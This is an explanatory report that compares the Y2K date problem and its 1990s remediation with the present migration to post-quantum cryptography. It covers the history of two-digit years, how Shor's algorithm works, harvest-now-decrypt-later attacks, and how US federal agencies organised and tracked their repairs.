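# Preparing for Y2K and for Quantum Code-Breaking: Technical Work Against a Known and an Unknown Deadline

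## The two-digit year and the quantum threat to encryption

The year 2000 problem, usually shortened to Y2K, was a fault in computer programs and chips that stored years as two digits. Such a system stored 1998 as 98, so it could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. From 1 January 2000, and in some cases years earlier, it could compute wrong ages, reject valid credit cards or stop working. During the 1990s governments and companies searched their systems for the fault, then repaired, replaced and tested them. This work is usually called remediation.

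Quantum computers threaten the cryptography that protects most internet traffic. A large enough one could break the public-key methods that computers use to agree on secret keys and check where a message came from. Nobody has built such a machine, which specialists call a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), but organisations have begun to replace the vulnerable methods with post-quantum cryptography (PQC), a process called migration. PQC runs on ordinary computers, and cryptographers believe that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can break it.

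### Why programs stored two digits

Memory in the IBM 7094, a large computer of the early 1960s, cost around a dollar a byte, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. By the late 1990s a dollar bought about a million bytes. Programs and data also went into the machine on 80-column punched cards, with one character to a column, so writing "19" before each year used up two columns.

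Disk space was also expensive. Leasing one megabyte cost about $175 a month in 1963, according to Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999). At that price, a company that kept one date for each of a million customers saved about $350 a month by leaving out the century. The article also gives an admittedly crude estimate that dates took up as much as 3% of early computer data and that dropping the "19" saved roughly 1% of all storage.

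The programmers expected their programs to be out of use before the shortcut mattered. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a consultant who had led Deloitte's international Y2K work, quotes Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve and had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s. Greenspan reportedly told Congress it "never entered our minds" that the programs would last more than a few years.

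Memory later became cheap, but the two digits stayed, mostly because new programs had to exchange data with old ones. The System/360 computers that IBM launched in 1964 had room for four-digit years. But Honeywell was selling an inexpensive machine that could run programs written for IBM's older 1401. IBM responded by making the System/360 run 1401 programs too, which, according to Invention & Technology, locked in two-digit years for another generation.

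### Which calculations fail

A person born on 10 November 1965 turned 35 on 10 November 2000. A program that computes age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year gets this right with four-digit years (2000 − 1965 = 35), but with two-digit years it computes 00 − 65 = −65.

The example comes from *Correcting Computer Operations Involving Two Digit Year Dates* (1998), a patent application for a Y2K repair. Most programs were not written to handle a minus sign, since nobody has a negative age, so they ignored it and recorded 65. A clerk would probably notice an age of −65, but 65 looks normal even though it is wrong by thirty years, and a pension system might act on it.

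Any calculation of elapsed time can go wrong like this. July 1998 to July 2005 is seven years, but a program that subtracts 98 from 05 and drops the sign gets 93, so it would miscalculate the interest on a mortgage. Nunno's briefing for Congress, *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* (1999), lists sorting and comparing dates as the other functions that fail. A program checking a credit card treats an expiry year of 00 as earlier than 98 and rejects the card. A program that sorts records by date puts those from 2000 ahead of those from 1999.

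All these errors occur only when a calculation uses one date before 2000 and another in 2000 or later. Subtracting 01 from 05 still gives four, and subtracting 65 from 99 still gives 34. The errors could occur before 2000 because programs that handled card expiry dates, bonds or life insurance had to process later dates as soon as somebody typed them in.

Thomas describes related faults that repair teams had to look for at the same time. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file. Others knew that century years are not leap years but forgot the exception for years divisible by 400, so they left 29 February 2000 out of the calendar. The clocks in many personal computers and industrial controllers also mishandled the change of century.

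A programmer could easily fix one date field by adding two digits or telling the program which century to assume. It was harder to predict what an unrepaired system would do. The Senate committee said it might halt suddenly, produce obviously wrong output, or produce bad data that nobody would detect until much later.

### Secret keys and public keys

Encryption uses a number called a key to scramble a message. In symmetric encryption, the receiver unscrambles the message with the same secret key that the sender used. The most common symmetric method, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), is fast and strong, but both sides need the key before they can use it. A customer's browser and a bank's server with no previous contact must therefore agree on a key without revealing it to anyone who may be listening.

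Public-key cryptography, which dates from the 1970s, solves this by giving each party two mathematically linked keys, a public key that anyone may have and a private key that the owner keeps secret. An ordinary computer would take impossibly long to work out the private key from the public one. The keys have two main uses. In key establishment, two parties agree on a shared secret key and then use it to encrypt their traffic with something like AES. In a digital signature, the owner of a private key signs a message, file or software update, and anyone with the public key can check who issued it and that nobody has altered it.

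Diffie–Hellman, the classic method of key establishment, can be shown with small numbers. Two parties openly agree on the numbers 11 and 2, and keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 11.

- The first party picks a secret number, 6, and computes 2⁶ = 64. The remainder is 9, and 9 goes over the line.
- The second party picks 3, computes 2³ = 8, and sends 8.
- Each raises the number received to the power of its own secret. Both 8⁶ and 9³ leave a remainder of 3.

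Now both hold the number 3, which neither has sent to the other. An eavesdropper has seen 11, 2, 9 and 8, and would have to work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. Mathematicians call this the discrete logarithm problem. Anyone can solve it by trial and error with 11, but no known method lets an ordinary computer solve it in a useful time with a prime number hundreds of digits long. Elliptic-curve schemes rely on the same kind of problem, with points on a curve in place of remainders.

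RSA, the other common public-key scheme, relies on the difficulty of factoring. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor that product can compute the secret key. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best attack without a quantum computer takes about 2¹¹² operations for a 2,048-bit product, a common size.

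### What Shor's algorithm does

As far as anyone knows, factoring and discrete logarithms are hard for ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor presented a way to solve both quickly on a quantum computer, then a hypothetical device. His paper *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* gives the full version.

Shor's algorithm finds a number's factors indirectly, by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 33, for example, we can pick another number, say 5, and divide its successive powers by 33. The remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then the list repeats. The tenth power is the first to leave a remainder of 1, so the "order" of 5 is 10.

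The factors of 33 can be found from the order. Half the order is 5, and the fifth power left a remainder of 23. One less than 23 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 33, and one more is 24, which shares the factor 3. In general, for a number n, a pick x and an order r, (x^(r/2) − 1)(x^(r/2) + 1) = x^r − 1, which is a multiple of n. So the two brackets between them contain all of n's factors, usually some in each. The method fails if r is odd or if the second bracket is a multiple of n. If n is the product of two different odd primes, a random pick works at least half the time, and after a failure one picks again.

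Almost all of this is school arithmetic that an ordinary computer does almost instantly. Only finding the order needs a quantum computer, because for a number of RSA size the list of remainders is far too long to write out.

The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit. A row of qubits can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of many numbers at once, but measuring it yields just one of them. Computing every power at the same time is no use by itself, because the measurement would return one remainder at random. Shor's algorithm adds a step, the quantum Fourier transform, that makes the weights of most outcomes cancel and leaves those that carry information about the order. In Shor's illustration, the first row of qubits can hold 256 different values and the order is 10, so the measured number very probably lies near a multiple of 25.6. A result of 77 gives the fraction 77/256.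 The nearest fraction with a denominator below 33 is 3/10, and its denominator is the order. Sometimes the fraction found this way reduces to a smaller denominator, and the run has to be repeated.

Shor calculated that the number of quantum steps grows only slightly faster than the square of the length of the number being factored. Doubling the length of an RSA key would make the quantum attack take only slightly more than four times as long, so longer keys are a poor defence. A closely related algorithm finds discrete logarithms, which would reveal the secret 6 in the Diffie–Hellman example to the eavesdropper. Together, the two algorithms break RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve schemes.

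Symmetric encryption is much less exposed, because AES has no such pattern for Shor's algorithm to exploit. The general quantum attack on it is Grover's algorithm, which searches through keys faster by cutting the number of tries to its square root. For AES with a 128-bit key, this means about 2⁶⁴ tries instead of 2¹²⁸. As Żarski and colleagues point out, the tries have to run one after another, and splitting them among many machines helps little. At a million tries a second, 2⁶⁴ of them would still take more than 500,000 years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the federal government, therefore does not call for replacing approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security, as MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reported in October 2026.

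Noise is the obstacle to running Shor's algorithm, because physical qubits, the hardware units, make errors too often for a long calculation. Engineers plan to combine many of them into one logical qubit, which corrects errors and behaves reliably. Żarski and colleagues put the requirement at one thousand to a few thousand logical qubits, or hundreds of thousands to millions of physical ones, compared with hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits in existing devices. A headline about a thousand-qubit computer nearly always refers to physical qubits, so it does not describe a machine close to breaking RSA.

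### Harvest now, decrypt later

Secrets are at risk even before a CRQC exists, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. This attack is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The recording includes the opening exchange in which the two parties established their key. Once a CRQC exists, its owner can run Shor's algorithm on that exchange, recover the AES key and read everything that followed. The strength of AES does not help, because the attacker never has to break it.

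The risk to encrypted data that someone has copied depends on how long the data must stay secret. A card number that expires in three years is probably safe from a machine that arrives in ten. A medical record sent in 2026 that should stay private for thirty years is exposed if anyone has a CRQC before 2056. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) names medical records and government secrets as information at risk. Switching to new cryptography later does not protect copies that somebody else already holds.

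Most signatures are different, because a forger who recovers a signing key in 2040 cannot use it to log in to a bank account in 2026. If the bank has stopped accepting the old kind of signature by 2040, the key is useless. For most signatures, it is therefore enough to finish switching to a new kind before a quantum computer can break the old one. The exceptions are signatures that people rely on for decades, such as those on long contracts, and devices with a fixed, built-in key for checking software updates. A satellite or an industrial controller with such a key could still accept forged updates long after other systems have switched.

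US policy follows the same order, though the deadlines are only a year apart. According to Help Net Security, the most sensitive federal systems have until the end of 2030 for key establishment and the end of 2031 for signatures.

### A fixed date and an unknown one

Everybody who worked on Y2K knew the deadline to the second, so the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, could plan backwards from it. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) recommended that agencies finish repairs by mid-1998, which left eighteen months for testing the repaired systems and putting them to work. Nobody knew how much would break, but teams could find out piece by piece by setting a test system's clock forward and watching what happened.

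The damage from quantum code-breaking is easier to foresee than its date. Cryptographers can already list the schemes that Shor's algorithm breaks, but they don't know when a machine will be able to run it at the required size. That depends on progress in hardware, error correction and the design of the attack, which could speed up or stall. Shor acknowledged that scaling up might "present fundamental difficulties". The public may not learn when such a machine arrives, since an intelligence service that had one would have strong reason to keep it secret. A manager planning backwards from a deadline has no date to start from unless a government sets one, and that date would be a policy decision that doesn't establish when the machine will arrive.

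Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, also has no known arrival date, and some of the preparation for it may take years. People who work on it study Y2K and the quantum threat because both required engineers to do slow, expensive work before the harm was visible, though only Y2K had a known deadline.

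## Early warnings about the year 2000, 1958 to 1993

Most accounts of the early warnings begin with Robert Bemer, an IBM programmer who helped create COBOL, the language in which businesses and governments wrote much of their software. According to Time's *The History And The Hype*, a group of Mormons wanted to use computers for a large genealogy project in the late 1950s. They could not use two-digit years because family records go back centuries. Bemer responded with COBOL's picture clause, which sets the size of each data field. It let programmers give a year four digits (PIC 9999) instead of two (PIC 99).

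COBOL programmers could therefore have avoided the fault from the start by typing two more nines, but few did. Time reports that Bemer and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying for four-digit years in 1960. The NESS's *Y2K and the Year 2038 Problem* (2017), a blog post, dates Bemer's discovery to 1958 but offers no evidence.

### A standard with two digits

According to Time, the White House ordered the National Bureau of Standards (later NIST) in 1967 to settle the argument over date formats. The Pentagon pressed for two-digit years, and the bureau kept them.

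Industry was drafting its own standard for dates sent between computers. *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange*, a January 1970 draft by American National Standards Committee X3, used two-digit years by default. Computers would send 1 July 1967 as 670701, or as 19670701 if an application needed the full year. The committee added the second option only after readers commented on an earlier draft, published in April 1968.

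The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) did the opposite in its own draft, making four digits the rule and accepting two "where no possible confusion can arise". Both bodies allowed either length and disagreed only about which should be the norm.

That disagreement mattered because the US government bought more computers and software than anyone else. According to *The Y2K Computer Bug* (1999), a history on a personal website, suppliers thought it wiser to follow their largest customer than to follow ISO. *Invention & Technology* reports that the Pentagon required two-digit years in all its COBOL programs. Around 1974, the Pentagon promised to adopt dates that included the century, but *Time* found that it then did nothing.

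### What Bemer wrote in the 1970s

*Time* magazine dates Bemer's first published warning to 1971. That year he printed *What's the Date?* (1971) in the *Honeywell Computer Journal*, which he edited. The article is mostly about the order of day, month and year. An American writes 1 April 1971 as 4-1-1971, which a Norwegian reads as 4 January, so ISO wanted everybody to put the year first. Bemer discussed shortened years only in a note. The new American standard let users cut the year to two digits or even one, and he urged "extreme caution" when machines processed such dates. He didn't explain the danger or mention the year 2000.

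Bemer's letters from the period, which survive in the same file as the American National Standards Committee X3 draft, show that he too was mainly concerned with the order of the year, month and day. In July 1970, while working at General Electric, he drafted an instruction to survey every date field in his division's files and in the software it supplied to customers, and then convert them gradually. Y2K teams did much the same work in the 1990s. But the format he prescribed for computers was YYMMDD, with a two-digit year.

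In January 1971 he told the committee that the saving from dropping one character was "zilch compared with the possible expense of confusion". He was discussing dates with a one-digit year, which a computer might mistake for another format, but the same reasoning would have been a good argument for four digits. In a 1975 memo he explained that ISO preferred four digits because people understood them better, and added that this was no help to computers.

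Bemer also campaigned without success for the US government to declare 1970 a national computer year. The Independent's obituary of him described this as an attempt to draw attention to the year 2000 problem. In a 1973 talk, Bemer listed eight possible goals for such a year, but none concerned dates.

Bemer's clear warning seems to have come in 1979, in the article "Time and the Computer" in the magazine *Interface Age*. He gave the same date in a statement from late 1997. By then he was selling a Y2K repair product and would have gained from claiming an earlier date, which makes 1979 more believable. ISO's secretary-general had already read the article in December 1978 and thanked him for it, but *Time* describes the response to Bemer's warnings as "nothing but derision". He retired in 1982.

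### Who met the fault early

Some organisations had to deal with the new century long before 2000 because they worked with distant dates. A thirty-year mortgage signed in 1970, for example, ran until 2000, so the lender's program had to handle the change of century in 1970 to calculate the date of the last payment. But a lender could extend the date fields in that one program and leave its other programs unchanged. Invention & Technology found that COBOL programmers used longer fields only when they had to.

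Ordinary businesses began to notice errors in the late 1980s. Thomas repeats a story that the British retailer Marks and Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900 and treated the tins as nearly ninety years old. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona in the United States, who was 104, received an invitation to join a class for four-year-olds. She was born in 1888, and subtracting only the last two digits of the years, 88 from 92, gives an age of 4.

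The New York Stock Exchange was among the few organisations that acted early. A December 1996 briefing for the British Parliament, which Thomas quotes, reported that the exchange had finished its Y2K project after seven years and $30 million, so it must have started around 1989.

Programmers were also discussing the fault among themselves. Jerome and Marilyn Murray wrote a book about it, *Computers in Crisis*. In January 1985, Kendall posted a message titled *Computer bugs in the year 2000* on the discussion network Usenet, recalling that he had noticed the problem years before while learning COBOL. He thought that many old programs were still running and that their owners had lost the source code, the version that people can read and edit.

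Bruner (1985) replied the next day with an example from a change of decade. A program that he had used in 1980 printed the year as "7:" because its author had never expected it to run after 1979. (The colon follows the 9 in the standard computer character set, so the program had simply counted one step too far.)

### Why so little happened

Storage cost, the usual explanation for two-digit years, accounts for them well in the 1960s but less well by the 1980s. According to Invention & Technology, the monthly cost of leasing a megabyte of disk space, in 1999 prices, fell from about $900 in 1963 to $130 in the early 1970s and roughly $2 in the early 1980s. By then, leaving the century out of a million dates saved only about $4 a month. Programmers writing new software in the 1980s had no good reason to leave out the two digits unless the software had to work with older data.

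Many programmers also believed their work would be gone by 2000. MIT Technology Review's *Why 2K?* (1999) gives this as one reason for the lack of foresight, along with the excitement of developing new applications. The belief seems sincere, but there was evidence against it as early as 1970. That year Bemer wrote about a friend at IBM who had run a program for the IBM 702, a machine from 1954, on a System/360 by making the new computer imitate older ones. The program ran slightly faster than on the original machine. Bemer complained that a shocking number of users still ran old programs this way. The 702 program had already lasted fifteen years, long enough for a program written in 1985 to reach 2000.

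It is harder to show that managers ignored the problem because they expected to have moved on. Thomas only suspects that some programmers who used the year 99 as an end-of-file marker expected to have another job by 1999. Many senior managers may not have known about the problem, and the people who understood it often didn't control the budget for repairing it. Thomas also cites a British survey of 535 organisations from May 1995, in which 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers. Only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

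Compatibility probably explains more of the delay after storage became cheap. A company that changed its own files to four-digit years still had to exchange data with banks, suppliers and government offices that used two digits. It could convert the dates at every exchange or persuade the others to change. The American standard allowed four digits if the sender explained the format, so two companies could agree to use them, but neither gained much by switching first.

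Even a change in the order of the digits in dates was hard to maintain inside one company. In December 1977 a manager in Bemer's part of Honeywell, which had taken over General Electric's computer business, recommended that staff write the year first. Eight months later he told them to go back to writing the month first in correspondence.

In 1997, Bemer himself attributed two-digit years in programs to everyday habit. People wrote years that way on paper, he argued, and programmers "were only trying to mechanize your own methods". This helps explain why the practice felt natural to programmers who had never had to worry about storage.

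### Whether waiting made sense

Putting off repairs was partly rational. The economist Paul David, whose argument Invention & Technology summarises, linked the delay to "just in time" engineering. A company can't recover money spent on a repair, and if it waits, circumstances may change or somebody may invent a better method.

This argument can be strong. Suppose a company replaces one in ten of its programs each year, chosen at random. A program from 1975 then has a 7% chance of still running in 2000 (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07), so a repair made in 1975 would probably be wasted. A program still running in 1990 has a 35% chance of lasting another ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so the case for repairing it is much stronger. Waiting also gave people time to develop better tools. By 1997 Bemer was offering a method that worked on object code, the version of a program that the computer runs, so it could repair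 programs whose source code had been lost.

But this argument applies only to repairing old programs. It doesn't justify writing new ones with two-digit years, since PIC 9999 took no more work than PIC 99 and by the 1980s the extra storage cost almost nothing. Companies that kept using two digits created more programs that somebody would later have to find and repair.

The old programs also became harder to repair as people forgot how they worked. Greenspan told Congress that his own were very poorly documented, and that he would have a "terribly difficult time" working through them thirty years later. Bemer cited estimates that the source code for as many as 40% of old programs had been lost. He had a commercial reason to stress this, because his product didn't need the source code, but Kendall, who had nothing to sell, had described the same problem in 1985.

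Nobody can say exactly how much the delay cost. *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke* (Uenuma, 2019) reports that US organisations spent an estimated $100 billion on Y2K, but they would have had to spend some of that whenever they started. The clearest effect of the delay was that it left less time for repairs. An organisation that began in 1993 and took as long as the New York Stock Exchange would have finished in 2000, with no room for setbacks. Late starters had to work faster or leave some systems unrepaired.

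### "Doomsday 2000"

Peter de Jager noticed the problem in the autumn of 1977, in his first job, as a computer operator at IBM. He was starting up a nationwide banking system and had to enter the date. According to Time, he typed 77 and wondered whether the century made any difference to the machine. When he told his manager that the computer would not work in 2000, the manager laughed and asked how old he was.

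In September 1993, the trade magazine *Computerworld* published "Doomsday 2000" by de Jager, by then a consultant. The article's opening, reproduced on the German website RVS, compares the industry to a driver about to hit the car in front. Time seems to slow down in a crash, he wrote, but it would not slow down for computer staff as 2000 approached.

According to Slate's summary, several IT experts de Jager interviewed for the article told him that many people in the industry didn't think the problem was real, and that those who did felt no pressure to act because 2000 was so far away. He had found the same at conferences when he asked people working on the problem to raise their hands. "If I get one in 10 respondents, I'm facing an enlightened group," he wrote. The true share was probably even lower, since people who attend a talk about a problem are likely to be more interested in it than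 their colleagues.

That same year, staff at NORAD, the North American air defence command, set their computers' clocks to 1 January 2000, and the missile warning system crashed, according to Time. Anyone with a spare computer could have run a similar test years earlier.

The article drew no immediate response. Wagner (1998) recalled in *The Year 2000 Problem* that around 1994 de Jager was still looking for new readers and sent it to the magazine *The Futurist*. The forecaster Paul Saffo told Uenuma that people had started preparing more than a decade in advance, which is roughly true of the New York Stock Exchange but not of most organisations. According to *Time*, IBM did not acknowledge the fault until 1995. Most of the large public and private repair programmes came after that.

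## How the year 2000 repairs were organised, 1993 to 1999

US federal officials first met jointly on Y2K in late 1995, two years after de Jager's article, and Congress held its first hearing on it in April 1996 (GAO, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, 2000). By the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 largest departments and agencies had worked out which of their systems needed repair. The other twelve accounted for about 70% of the expected cost.

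GAO published the final version of its assessment guide the following month. It wrote the guide for federal agencies, but other organisations used it too, and company projects followed much the same steps. The number of systems and the connections among them made the work hard, though no single step was especially difficult. For many organisations, this was the largest computer project they had ever run.

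### Finding the systems

The guide's first phase, awareness, was a job for managers. The head of an agency had to issue a written policy, appoint a Y2K manager and name a contact in each part of the organisation. GAO doubted that computer staff could get enough money or cooperation without this backing.

The second phase, assessment, started with an inventory. For each system, staff recorded who owned it, what work depended on it, what language it was written in, what machine it ran on, which other systems it exchanged data with, and whether its source code still existed.

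Many organisations had no such list. Thomas once addressed the 60 departmental IT directors of a large British group and found that none was confident they could rebuild the key systems without introducing errors. Typically, programmers had corrected their own copies of the software, left no notes and then changed jobs. Some inventories were also very large. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms.

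GAO warned that agencies might not have time to repair every system, so agencies had to rank them. Mission-critical systems, which an agency needed to do its main work, came first, and minor ones could wait. Agencies also had to consider when each system would first fail, because some would fail well before 2000.

### Four ways to repair a date

In the third phase, renovation, teams repaired, replaced or retired systems. The most thorough repair was expansion, which added two digits to every stored year. It left no ambiguity about the century and made the software easier to maintain. But it was also the most expensive way to repair old software, because a team had to change programs, files and databases together, along with every system that exchanged data with them. When one system was ready before another, GAO advised agencies to build "bridges" that converted dates as data passed between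 them.

Windowing, which was cheaper, kept the two-digit years and added a rule for which century each one belonged to. In Thomas's example, 00 to 19 mean 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 mean 1920 to 1999. With this rule, the pension program that computed 00 − 65 = −65 now computes 2000 − 1965 = 35, without any change to the stored data.

But the window covers only a hundred years. With this cut-off, a person born in 1915 appears to have been born in 2015. In 2020 the program reads the current year as 1920, and the original fault returns. Connected systems also need the same cut-off. If a lender's window ends in 2019 and its customer's in 2049, the lender's computer reads a loan due in year 30 as due in 1930, while the customer's reads it as due in 2030.

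Some teams used a sliding window, which moves forward with the current date. This prevents the failure in 2020 but can change the meaning of old records. If the window runs from 80 years before the current year to 19 years after, a program reads the two-digit year 20 as 1920 when it runs in 2000, but as 2020 when it runs in 2001.

A third method used the calendar's 28-year cycle. Weekdays repeat every seven days and leap years every four years, so between 1901 and 2099 any two years 28 years apart have the same weekdays and the same leap days. A repair team could leave the program's arithmetic alone, subtract 28 from each year entering the program and add 28 back to each year leaving it. The year 2000 becomes 72 and 1965 becomes 37, and the difference is still 35. A payroll program that pays people on Fridays still picks the right days.

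Shifting dates back 28 years avoided most changes inside the program, but dates had to be converted for every screen, printout and data exchange. The two digits could represent only the years 1928 to 2027, so birth dates before 1928 failed immediately and the method would stop working in 2028. Holidays that depend on the moon were also wrong because the program treated 2000 as 1972, when Easter fell on 2 April instead of 23 April.

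A cruder version was to set a machine's clock back and leave it there. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that many countries and organisations did this, and described the rollbacks as temporary fixes that would need redoing.

The fourth option was to replace the system. This could remove the fault completely, and suppliers and consultants often recommended it because it earned them more. But Thomas found that most companies could not resist adding new features, which made the projects longer. Many ran short of time as the end of 1999 approached and cut their testing short. Federal agencies mostly chose repair. In August 1998, according to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), they were repairing 40% of their mission-critical systems and replacing 9%.

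In 1996, Thomas reports, fixing business software on large computers cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 because programmers were becoming scarce. Instead it fell to a few cents, as automatic tools became good at finding and correcting dates. Repairing a program of 300,000 lines would have cost at least $300,000 at the 1996 price, but perhaps $10,000 at the later one. Waiting therefore saved some organisations money, as Paul David's argument about delay would predict, though only because others had started early enough to pay for the tools.

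### Testing with the clocks set forward

GAO expected the fourth phase, validation, to take more than a year and over half of the budget. Programmers who change thousands of lines of old code introduce new errors, and a program that works alone may fail when it receives data from another. Agencies therefore tested each piece of software alone, then related pieces together, then the complete system, and finally the complete system with real data.

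The tests included running a system with its clock set forward and back. GAO recommended a separate test facility, because a live system with its clock set to 2000 could corrupt the agency's working records.

These tests turned up faults that nobody had predicted. In mid-1997 the carmaker Chrysler shut an assembly plant and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system then blocked anyone from entering or leaving, and the time clocks, which the company needed to pay its staff, stopped working. When engineers ran a similar test on the computers for London's Millennium Dome, the error messages scrolled off the screen faster than anyone could read them.

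GAO estimated that formal testing finds only 80% to 90% of software errors and that the rest appear in use. So it wanted agencies to finish by autumn 1999, which would give them a few months to run the repaired systems and correct what the tests had missed. This was the fifth phase, implementation.

Agencies also had to plan for failure. They worked out which services a breakdown would interrupt, wrote procedures for doing the work by hand or through a contractor, and tested the plans. At the Department of Energy, a file transfer failed because software built for two-digit years received four-digit ones, so staff used their backup plan and sent the data on magnetic tape. In May 1999 OMB ordered every agency, including those that had finished their repairs, to submit such plans, because a failure elsewhere could still affect them.

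### Chips inside machines

Embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, medical devices and factory machinery, needed a different approach. A repair team could search a payroll program for dates, but the software in an embedded system often belonged to the manufacturer and had no documentation. A controller might also take the time from several clocks in different components. A backup controller was little help because it usually had the same design and would fail at the same moment.

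Owners had to ask the manufacturer about a machine or test it. In June 1998 the building company Bovis wrote to warn the owners of 870 buildings that heating, ventilation and alarms might fail. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts stopped. Also in 1998, a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing to happen, but the reactor shut down.

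Many industrial controllers were ordinary personal computers. Owners could fix some of these by setting the date once in the new year. Others had start-up software that rejected any date after 1999 and reset the clock to 1994, so their owners had to replace either that software or the whole computer.

Nobody knew how many chips would fail. A British government report put the number of embedded systems at about 7 billion in 1996, and research the following year found that around 5% failed Y2K tests. The Senate committee heard forecasts of 2% to 3% in late 1998 and early 1999. By the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had cut the expected rate to 0.001%. For 7 billion systems, that is a drop from at least 140 million expected failures to 70,000.

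Results from the food company Kraft help explain the high early figures. Kraft tested 832 factory controllers and found that about 83 used dates. Of those, about three (4%) had a fault. A survey of only date-handling equipment would therefore have found a fault rate ten times higher than a survey of all equipment. Kraft still had to test all 832 because it treated every one as critical to safety or quality and could not tell in advance which were faulty.

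### Pressure on federal agencies

At first the White House left most of the work to the agencies. OMB's *5th Quarterly Report* (1998) describes a strategy "predicated on agency accountability", in which each agency ran its own repairs and, from May 1997, reported every quarter. According to Ferris's *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (1997), no agency admitted to being behind schedule in the first round of reports.

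Congress put pressure on agencies by grading them publicly. Stephen Horn, who chaired the House subcommittee that held the first Y2K hearing, began issuing report cards in 1996. The Department of Energy later told GAO that the grades got the attention of senior managers. Congressional committees held more than 100 hearings on Y2K within four years. In a 1996 letter to President Clinton, quoted by Slate, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan suggested that Clinton might want the military to take command.

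OMB started its own ranking in September 1997, putting four agencies in the bottom tier for insufficient progress, twelve in the middle tier and eight in the top one. In early 1998 it also moved the deadline for finishing repairs from December to September 1998, and the deadline for having the repaired systems in use from November to March 1999. In June 1998, OMB's *Progress Addressing the Year 2000 Computer Problem in Mission Critical Systems* (DeSeve, 1998) required monthly progress plans from the agencies that were lagging.

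The effort still had no single leader in November 1997, when Senator Robert Bennett wrote to Clinton to propose a Y2K "czar". Three months later Clinton signed Executive Order 13073, which created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. The order set the goal of preventing disruption to any critical federal system and required agency heads to give the work the highest priority.

Clinton chose John Koskinen to chair the council. Koskinen already knew the agencies because he had been OMB's deputy director for management for three years until July 1997 (White House, *Press Briefing by John Koskinen*, 1998). He met the heads of the slower agencies every month. Outside the government he had to rely on persuasion. The council set up more than 25 working groups, each led by a federal agency, for industries such as electricity and telecommunications, and worked with over 250 organisations.

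Agencies' figures improved quickly after that. The table combines OMB's quarterly data from its *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), Government Executive's *OMB cracks down on Y2K slowpokes* (1998) and other accounts. "Ready" means a system could handle dates in both centuries.

| Data from | Mission-critical systems | Share ready | Expected federal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 7,649 | 21% | $2.8 billion |
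| August 1997 | – | – | $3.8 billion |
| November 1997 | 8,589 | – | $3.9 billion |
| February 1998 | 7,850 | 35% | $4.7 billion |
| May 1998 | 7,336 | 40% | $5.0 billion |
| August 1998 | 7,343 | 50% | – |
| November 1998 | – | 61% | – |
| February 1999 | – | 79% | $6.75 billion |
| May 1999 | 6,190 | 93% | $8.05 billion |
| December 1999 | – | 99.9% | – |

Some of this progress came from shortening the list of mission-critical systems, from which agencies removed 514 between February and May 1998. The 2,914 systems that GAO counted as ready in May were 40% of the shorter list, but would have been 37% of the earlier total of 7,850. More than half of the quarter's improvement therefore came from the shorter list. An agency could improve its grade by dropping a system as well as by repairing it, though this wasn't necessarily cheating, since GAO had told agencies to concentrate on the systems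 that mattered most.

The percentages also included systems that had never had the fault. These systems made up just over half of the 3,692 that agencies reported as ready in August 1998, according to CBS News. The agencies also supplied the figures themselves. According to a review by the Department of Commerce (1999), the department reported 80% of its critical systems as ready in November 1998, but until recently had not checked the numbers from its bureaus.

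Even so, most of the improvement after mid-1998 must have been real. The number of ready systems almost doubled in a year, from 2,914 to 5,780, while the total fell by only 1,146. Progress was fastest between November 1998 and May 1999, around the March deadline, which 13 of the 24 large agencies met. The deadline probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the $3.35 billion in emergency money Congress provided in October 1998, and from agencies' new ability to rehire retired staff without cutting their pay or pension.

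### Disclosure, audits and lawsuits

Congress could summon the head of an agency, but it had much less power over private companies. The Senate committee concluded that there was no time to write new rules for whole industries and direct regulation was practical only where strong regulators already existed. Banks had supervisors who could demand evidence of repairs, while small chemical producers had none. Insurance companies had regulators, but GAO was still reporting gaps in those regulators' Y2K oversight in December 1999.

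Securities law reached more companies. In 1997 Bennett introduced a bill, the CRASH Protection Act, to make listed companies tell investors about their Y2K risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these companies' disclosures, responded by clarifying that existing anti-fraud rules covered Y2K. It later took action against brokers that failed to report on their readiness. The bill did not pass, but Bennett got much of what he wanted, because the threat of it made the SEC redouble its efforts, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

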